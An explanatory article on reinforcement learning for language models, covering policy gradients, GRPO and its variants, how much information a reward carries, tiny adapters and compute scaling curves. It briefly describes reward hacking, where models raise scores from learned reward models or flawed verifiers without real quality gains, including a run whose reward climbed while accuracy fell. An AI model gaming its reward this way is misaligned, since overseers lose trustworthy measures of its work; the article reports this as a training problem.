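# The efficiency and generalisation limits of reinforcement learning for language models

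## How does reinforcement learning train a language model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods in which a system acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. For decades researchers tested it mainly on board games, video games and simulated robots. When developers apply it to a language model, the action is writing an answer. The score comes from a person, from a second model that predicts people's judgements, or from a program that checks the result. Since late 2024 developers have relied heavily on checking programs to train models that reason at length through mathematics and code and, more recently, models that operate software over many steps. Researchers disagree about how efficiently this training improves models and how far the improvements extend beyond the tasks used in training. The disagreement matters for forecasts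 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and much of it depends on how a single training step works.

### The model before RL

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In pre-training, developers set these probabilities by running the model over a very large body of text and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable.

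Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given even when the user wants an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answers in two sentences.

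Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to predict example answers token by token, much as in pre-training. The examples can include a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The model can use a chain of thought as working space because each token it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow.

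SFT requires a person or another model to write the answer first, but RL requires only a way to score an answer. Lambert adds that SFT pushes the model toward one particular text, token by token, whereas RL from human feedback compares whole responses and so also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

### One update, step by step

A model might, for example, attempt a mathematics problem with a known answer several times. The attempts differ because software draws the tokens at random. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A verifier, here a program with the answer key, gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then has to convert these rewards into changes to the model's parameters.

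It does so with the policy gradient, "policy" being the RL term for whatever chooses the actions, in this case the model. For single answers the formula is:

∇J(θ) = E[ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here J is the average reward the model can expect, θ its parameters, x the problem, yₜ the token at position t, π the probability the model gave that token, and R the reward for the whole rollout. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable. Each update adds up these directions over all the tokens in a rollout, multiplies the sum by the reward, averages over rollouts, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

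The formula doesn't identify which tokens led to the reward. If a correct rollout contains a mistake the model later recovered from, the update reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Only averaging over many rollouts separates useful steps from useless ones, so the raw estimate is very noisy.

A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. As long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout it is judging, the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged and can reduce the noise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in earlier work on language models, estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the average reward of several rollouts on the same problem as the baseline. Each rollout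 i then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage takes the place of R in the policy gradient, and every token in the rollout receives the same one.

Suppose two of the model's eight rollouts are correct, and a correct rollout earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and, less strongly, lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones.

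| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | none |

GRPO also limits how far one round of updates can move the model. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops pushing once the ratio leaves a narrow range, which is called clipping. Clipping restricts rare tokens most. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that with the common setting of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. An unusual but useful step therefore needs many rounds to become common. Many versions of GRPO also add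 a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, though *DAPO* leaves it out.

Training repeats this loop thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a base model with no SFT. The run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem.

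### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance prompts" for such problems.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how the signal depends on the split. If k of G rollouts are correct, with at least one of each kind, the update on that problem equals

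√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of the correct rollouts − average direction of the wrong ones)

The multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.433 in the worked example. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong. The derivation assumes right-or-wrong rewards and ignores clipping, so it is more accurate for the first update after fresh sampling than for later ones.

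If the model's pass rate on a problem (the share of its rollouts that succeed) is p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group succeed or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, that is about 10% at a pass rate of 25%, 66% at 5% and 92% at 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems for which other researchers had recorded 64 attempts each by a small Llama model. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. About 11% of the problems were solved either never or always in the recorded attempts, and the calculation assumes these give no signal at any group size. The 11% figure is probably a little high, since a model that fails 64 times may still succeed on the thousandth try.

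*DAPO* discards unanimous groups and samples more problems until the batch contains only mixed ones. Adding this step to a recipe that already had several other fixes raised the AIME score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 42 to 50. The discarded rollouts still took computation to generate, but the ByteDance team found that the model reached the same performance sooner with the filter.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the worked case become +0.75 and −0.25. It also drops a term that depends on answer length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculated that, on Big-Math with very large groups, the division raises the share of the total update going to problems with pass rates below 10% or above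 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

None of these variants gets a training signal from a problem the model never solves. Training on other problems may still lift the pass rate on that problem above zero, because it changes the same parameters. But the model has to solve a problem at least once before it can learn from it directly, so researchers who ask whether RL adds abilities measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before and after training.

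### Where the reward comes from

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer to check a response against. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers for SFT and then rank alternative outputs from the model. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output people will prefer, and then used its predictions as the reward for RL. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

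A reward model only approximates human judgement, and RL is good at finding where the approximation fails. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score goes up but the quality it should measure does not. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. The later model R1 also had to write well and be helpful, so they added preference-based rewards, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because longer exposure may lead to hacking, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

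A checkable reward comes from a test instead of a learned judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where it fits: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. It names one remaining failure, a solution that passes the check without being correct. This is a large exception, because unit tests miss some cases and a reward that combines several measures can also go wrong. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of small training runs, Verma reports one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

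### From single answers to long tasks

So far each rollout has been one answer to one question, but an agent's rollout can take many turns. An agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs a search or a command, reads the result, and decides what to do next. An environment supplies the tasks, the tools and the verifier. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in five environments, including a shopping website and a simulated household. They used eight rollouts per task, with up to 30 turns per rollout in the household.

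The update rule hardly changes, but each reward now covers more choices. In the household task, the model gets a 1 or a 0 at the end, and that number is used to judge every choice along the way. If the agent opens the right cupboard on turn 4 and abandons the task on turn 25, the update discourages both. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) describes outcome-only rewards as highly sparse and reviews attempts to score the intermediate steps as well. *DeepSeekMath* had already tried this on mathematics, using a learned model to grade each reasoning step. Step-level scores give more information about where a rollout went wrong, but they usually reintroduce a learned judge and the risk of reward hacking.

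### A short history

RL from human preferences came first. In 2017 researchers used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. By 2019 and 2020 others had applied the idea to text summaries, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general instructions. RL for reasoning became public in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* presented o1, a model trained by large-scale RL on its own chain of thought. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish its training recipe. DeepSeek published one in January 2025, but it had gaps. Using the same base model, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua first scored 30 points on AIME, where DeepSeek had reported 47, and needed several changes to reach 50. By 2026 much of the research had moved to agents, and Verma was training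 search agents on one or a few GPUs.

### Three claims that people run together

Critics of this training often make three claims together: that RL is inefficient, that it generalises poorly, and that AGI is therefore further off than its developers think. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

Inefficiency in reinforcement learning can mean using a lot of computation, needing many examples or attempts, or getting little information from each reward. A method can be inefficient in one of these ways but not another. For example, it can need few problems but a great many attempts at each. OpenAI called o1's training "highly data-efficient" without saying how many examples it used. In the same announcement, it plotted accuracy against computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor.

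RL generalises poorly when it improves a model mainly on the tasks it was trained on. This is a separate problem from cost, since an expensive run could still improve a model at nearly everything. Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in the household environment, which raised its score there from 27 to 92 but its scores in the other four environments by only about 3 points on average. However, their experiments used small models, each trained in a single environment, and they got better all-round results by mixing environments, so it is unclear from these results what larger and broader training would do.

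Even if RL is inefficient and its gains stay close to the training tasks, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off. Developers may still be able to afford enough inefficient RL, or find a better algorithm. If the gains are narrow, developers may build environments for most of the work that matters, or rely on pre-training for generality and use RL only to make the model reliable. AGI could also be far off even if RL were efficient and its gains spread widely, for instance because too much valuable work has no trusted verifier.

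## How much information does a reward carry?

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verifier that marks a rollout right or wrong therefore supplies at most one bit, however long the rollout is. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues from this that pre-training gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much information to learn from as RL does for the same computation (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

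### One bit for ten thousand tokens

Ord starts by counting the information in pre-training. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and GPT-4 about 100,000. Picking one of N equally likely tokens takes log₂ N bits, which is 15.6 for the smaller vocabulary and 16.6 for the larger, so a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token. The average falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can also use the preceding text. Ord takes 3 bits per token as typical of most of pre-training.

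Ord had to estimate the length of an RL rollout, since the large developers don't usually publish it. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token. The gap is larger for agents. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including the tokens it read. Ord guesses that o3 would write about a million tokens on tasks that it completes half the time, which take a person about an hour and a half. One bit per million tokens is about three million times less than 3 bits per token.

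These ratios are per token, but they roughly hold for computation too, because both methods run the model forwards and backwards over each token. The gap in computation is probably somewhat wider, because the model has to write a rollout one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than processing a finished text.

The pre-training estimate in this comparison is less certain than it looks. Ord checks his 3 bits against GPT-4, which he assumes has a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and was trained on ten trillion tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, but only if a network can fill all its storage. John Schulman, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token, and the gap for mathematics problems would fall from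 30,000-fold to 2,000-fold, which is still large.

Schulman arrived at a similar ratio, about 1,000 for rollouts of a few thousand tokens. He also showed why the limit holds for a model of any size. The update from one rollout is a direction multiplied by an advantage. Because the model wrote the rollout itself, the direction alone contains nothing new about which answers the verifier accepts. Only the advantage does. If the advantage can take B distinct values, then

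I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

Here G is the update, R is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, and I is the information G contains about R, given everything earlier in training. H(Adv) is the uncertainty about the advantage before the verifier runs. For right-or-wrong rewards, the limit is one bit per rollout, or eight bits for a group of eight. Schulman restricts the claim to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what its tools return could learn more from the same rollout.

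Partial credit also raises the limit. In principle, a reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. He also says that he is comparing upper limits, so a model may learn much less than the limit under either method.

### Rare successes carry even less

A rollout yields a full bit only when the model passes half the time. If it almost always fails, one more failure is hardly news. For a pass rate p, the average information in a right-or-wrong reward is the binary entropy:

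H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 1%, the success term is 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066 and the failure term is 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.014, for a total of 0.08 bits.

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Tokens per bit, with 10,000-token rollouts | Chance that a group of eight contains a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 7.7% |
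| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877,000 | 0.8% |

Longer rollouts mean fewer rollouts for the same computation, and pass rates near 0% or 100% mean fewer bits from each, so the two effects multiply. The formula is also symmetrical, so a pass rate of 99% gives the same 0.08 bits as a pass rate of 1%. Ord points out that training a model to be reliable could therefore take a lot of computation. Many practical uses need success rates above 99%, and a model may have to train for them on tasks it already does well, where each rollout provides little information.

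Supervised learning provides much more information than a reward does on hard questions. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% gains 6.6 bits from seeing that answer. If it instead guesses and finds out only whether the guess was right, it gains 0.08 bits on average.

One fault readers found in this comparison when it first circulated was that its graph plotted −log₂ p for supervised learning, which is the information in one particular outcome, against H(p) for RL, which is an average over success and failure. This made RL seem to yield more information at pass rates above 50%. When both are averages, RL never yields more than supervised learning. Suppose three possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Seeing the right one yields 1.49 bits on average, while drawing a guess from the same probabilities and learning whether it was right yields 0.91. If there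 are only two possible answers, both methods yield the same amount, because a wrong guess reveals the right answer.

The original argument also counted the rarity of success twice. It used the entropy formula, which already accounts for that rarity, and then added that a model needs very large batches to see any success at all. The corrected version treats the remaining problem as noise, which is a real difficulty. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure 0.015, so most of the information comes from rare successes.

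### How little RL has to store

If RL delivers so few bits, the result of the training ought to fit into a small change to the model. Schulman tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and γ is a constant. The width of B is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and the adapter for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, against 8 billion in the model.

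One of Schulman's runs used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 32 rollouts each. The rewards carried at most 320,000 bits in total, which a rank-1 adapter should have ample room to store. Within the noise of the runs, the adapter matched the peak accuracy of training all 8 billion parameters, both on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Schulman chose Llama because Alibaba's Qwen models, which many researchers use for such experiments, had seen data in pre-training that improves their mathematics. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems produced almost identical learning curves for every rank and for full training.

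In supervised training, the low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. This contrast makes the capacity explanation more convincing than the RL result alone. At one bit per rollout, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that run.

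Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the original matrix, and the P matrices are fixed random mixtures of those directions. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which the whole network can share. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes.

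With 13 parameters and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already had SFT, went from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. With 120 parameters it reached 95%. SFT with the same budgets reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems and tested the model on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Trained parameters | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
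| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

So 13 parameters give about two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and 196 give 87%. The untrained and fully trained scores come from another group's runs, so small differences mean little. The headline 15-point rise on GSM8K, from 76%, needs more caution. In these harder experiments, the same untrained model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and 13 parameters add less than 4 points, so part of that rise may reflect the test setup, such as how the model formats its answers.

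The choice of model matters too. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable parameters, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, replaced the policy gradient with a search. It tries a setting of the TinyLoRA parameters, counts how many training problems the model solves, and uses the counts so far to choose the next setting. Across ten models, the search matched or beat GRPO with four or fewer parameters. They also used the search to optimise accuracy when the model always takes its most probable token. On average over the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it passed GRPO's final score on that measure after about 2,000 attempts, while GRPO used 101,000. GRPO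 cannot train on that measure directly, so the comparison favours the search. Even so, the search achieved this result using about 2,000 right-or-wrong marks, which contain at most about 2,000 bits of information.

All of these experiments used mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) added programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. They trained an ordinary adapter with RL, trained a TinyLoRA copy to imitate it, and then rounded the copy's parameters. The copies kept 84–97% of the performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. This shows that what RL taught fits in a tiny adapter, but not that rewards alone would be enough to learn it there, because the copies learned from token-by-token comparison with a teacher. On mathematics, training the tiny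 adapter directly with RL earned lower rewards than training it by imitation.

A small update also leaves little room for memorising the training problems. Zhu and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall on new problems of the same kind by at most about √(C ln 2 / 2m), leaving out smaller terms, where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. For 13 parameters of 16 bits each and the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, this limit is about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, it is more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The bound does not cover other kinds of problem.

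Other results conflict on how small an adapter can be. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that a single direction per weight matrix, extracted from models already trained with RL, preserves most of their performance on MATH. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared over 12 kinds of adapter and found that rank-1 adapters severely limited reasoning, contrary to Schulman's result. Both findings could be right, because a good solution may take few bits to describe and still be hard to reach by training only a few parameters.

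### From few bits to large gains

A method that delivers few bits could still improve a model a lot. Bits measure how many alternatives a message can rule out, not how much better the remaining one is. Thirty bits can single out one item from a billion. If one of a billion small changes to a model makes it check its work before answering, thirty bits that identify that change could raise its scores a great deal.

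Morris and colleagues suggest why the bits in a reward might be relevant to getting the answer right. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce every token of an example, including wording that doesn't affect the answer, and nothing in the data marks which tokens matter. In RL, features that lead to correct answers correlate with high rewards over many rollouts. Other features appear in both good and bad rollouts, so their effects cancel out.

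The same reasoning applies to pre-training. Most of the 3 bits in a typical token concern things like which synonym the writer happened to prefer, while a reward mostly concerns success at the task. RL therefore provides less information than pre-training, but a larger share of it is useful to a developer who cares about that task. This would explain why RL can produce large gains within tens to thousands of steps, when pre-training achieves almost nothing in that many. Reward bits can also be noise, since lucky guesses and flaws in the verifier can earn rewards.

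This account also explains why RL on language models needs a strong base model. A small number of bits can specify only a small change, so most of what the task requires must already be in the parameters. Systems that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen, and needed enormous amounts of play. Developers of language models now often add a stage called mid-training, which is more next-token training on text that resembles the behaviour they want. This raises the pass rate before RL starts and reduces how much RL has to change the model. Morris and colleagues theorise that in their experiments the model already had the knowledge it needed and changed only its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

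Other parts of the account are more speculative, such as the proposal that noise in pre-training keeps a model from settling into the finer adjustments that a particular task rewards, and that RL's cleaner signal lets it do so. This rests on an analogy with pre-training, where the model's prediction error also falls suddenly when developers lower the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) late in the process. But the similarity between the curves is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

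Policy gradients usually beat SFT on a model's own successful rollouts, even though SFT scores every token. This is weaker evidence for the account than it seems, because the model wrote those rollouts, and the only new information about the task is that the verifier accepted them. By Schulman's reasoning, both methods get at most one bit per rollout, and SFT on successes alone also discards the failures.

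Even a well-targeted reward is no help if the rollouts yield no information. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model diagnoses failures in AI training runs. Their verifier gave partial credit, so a rollout could carry more than one bit. Even so, 15 steps of GRPO raised the base model's score on the hard tasks only from 0.311 to 0.314, while SFT on 1,200 example answers raised it to 0.785. Fifteen steps is a short run, but 60 steps of GRPO after SFT added only 0.22 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The model's remaining errors were mostly the same in every rollout, which probably left GRPO little signal.

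Fast gains therefore depend on a base model that produces some good attempts and some worse ones. Developers have no general rule yet for predicting whether rewards will be enough. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem the question of when right-or-wrong rewards suffice and when a model needs richer supervision.

### Longer tasks widen the gap

Some abilities take many bits to learn, however well a developer targets the training signal. Suppose a job requires a million unrelated facts of ten bits each. At one bit per rollout, RL would need at least ten million rollouts to teach them, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero used. Pre-training could in principle supply the same ten million bits in a little over three million tokens.

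Ord suspects that this shortage of information will limit the breadth of what models learn. RL made DeepMind's Atari agents superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually hindered learning another. Pre-training, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects that their developers had not targeted. He hypothesises that RL can still take a model very far on the tasks it trains on, but that unplanned gains elsewhere will become rarer as developers rely more on RL.

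The signal-to-noise account does not solve the problem of long rollouts, because a final reward comes only once per rollout, however relevant it is. Moving from 10,000-token answers to million-token projects cuts the bits per token by a factor of 100. An agent that worked on month-long projects would get one bit per project, and less if it nearly always failed.

When rollouts get longer during RL training, this reduces the slope of a graph of performance against the logarithm of computation. If RL instead always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pre-training for the same information, the graph would shift sideways and keep its slope. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the average answer lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. When length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100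 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. This may partly explain why Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, finds such slow returns to RL training in OpenAI's published results.

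## How does performance grow with training compute?

OpenAI published its curves without the training recipe behind them, so other researchers had to measure the returns to RL themselves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) to measure them, mostly at Meta. For comparison, they put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours on an older chip, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

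### The sigmoid curve

Most of the runs used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT on example reasoning. The training problems came from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of them at random and trained on the rest, going through them several times. Each update used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. Every 100 steps, they measured performance as the model's average pass rate over 16 attempts at each held-out problem. The held-out problems were new to the model but of the same kind as the training problems.

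The measurements fit this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A. B sets the steepness, and a larger B means that most of the gain happens over a narrower range of compute. The curve is a sigmoid, or stretched S, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

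Suppose R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.7 and B = 1. At C_mid, the fraction C_mid/C is 1, so the pass rate is 0.3 + 0.4/2 = 0.50. At ten times that compute it is 0.3 + 0.4/1.1 = 0.66, and at a hundred times it is 0.3 + 0.4/1.01 = 0.70. The first tenfold increase after the midpoint adds 16 percentage points and the next adds about 3. If B were 2, the pass rate would reach 0.70 after the first tenfold increase.

Researchers usually fit pre-training results with a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted this to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. The two formulas become the same once C is much larger than C_mid, so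 the sigmoid has the advantage of also being able to use data from earlier in the run.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Khatri and colleagues used the curve to compare recipes. A change that raises A improves the model's final performance, while a change that raises B or lowers C_mid lets the model reach the same performance with less compute. They tested changes one at a time on a recipe close to GRPO, then combined the best into a recipe they named ScaleRL.

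Numerical precision had one of the largest effects on the ceiling. In a large RL system, some processors generate rollouts while others compute updates. The two groups run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small mismatches distort it. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

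The way the recipe limits each update also affected the ceiling. Unlike clipping, a method called CISPO keeps every token in the update and only caps its weight. It reached a much higher ceiling than the clipping used in *DAPO*. With *DAPO*'s clipping, the ceiling also changed with the clipping threshold.

Other choices mainly affected speed. In PipelineRL, the processors that generate rollouts receive new parameters as soon as they are ready, even halfway through a rollout, so less hardware sits idle. With this method, the model reached nearly the same ceiling using much less compute. Changing how the advantage was normalised, including to the methods used in GRPO and Dr. GRPO, made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

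The fitted values for some of the larger runs show how much the ceiling depends on the set-up:

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Same, with rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Same, with a batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
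| ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches both raise the performance ceiling but slow progress towards it. On the fitted curves, the long-rollout run had made half of its eventual gain after 11,272 GPU-hours, while the standard run had made 95% of a smaller eventual gain. A developer who stopped there could easily have picked the wrong recipe. The opposite mistake is to keep training with a recipe that has levelled off. Khatri and colleagues warn in their conference slides that longer training cannot make up for a low ceiling. Scout, the larger model, passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute, although that comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train Scout.

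The division between changes that affect the ceiling and changes that affect speed is not firm. When Khatri and colleagues removed components from the finished ScaleRL recipe one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most of the ceilings were too close together to tell apart. Restoring *DAPO*'s clipping lowered the speed parameter B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly moved the ceiling A. The precision fix, which added nine points in the original recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. Several of the changes probably fix the same instability, so each appears to matter much only when the others are missing. Each ceiling also applies only to one model, recipe and set of problems, so a run that levels off doesn't show that RL can achieve nothing more.

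### How well early training predicted later training

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the points from the second half fell close to it. They ran the same check on Scout, fitting the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and testing it up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same ScaleRL run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

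This is a good result, but the test was easier than the headline figure suggests. With the fitted values for the longest run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run could add at most about 3 percentage points. The curve kept flattening, as predicted, rather than growing without limit as the power law implies. But the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the ceiling from the steep part of the curve, when a developer would most like to know it.

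The method also requires a stable run. The GRPO recipe that Khatri and colleagues took from DeepSeek's work broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The cause seems to have been truncation, where a rollout reaches the length limit before it gives an answer. In runs with the standard batch size, once 10–15% of rollouts were truncated, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. The sigmoid formula does not account for this drop. ScaleRL kept truncations below 5% for most of training, partly by interrupting long reasoning with an instruction to write the final answer.

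### The log-linear law

Several reports from 2026 use a simpler formula:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The formula has no upper limit on the pass rate. If b is 0.1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds ten percentage points, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000.

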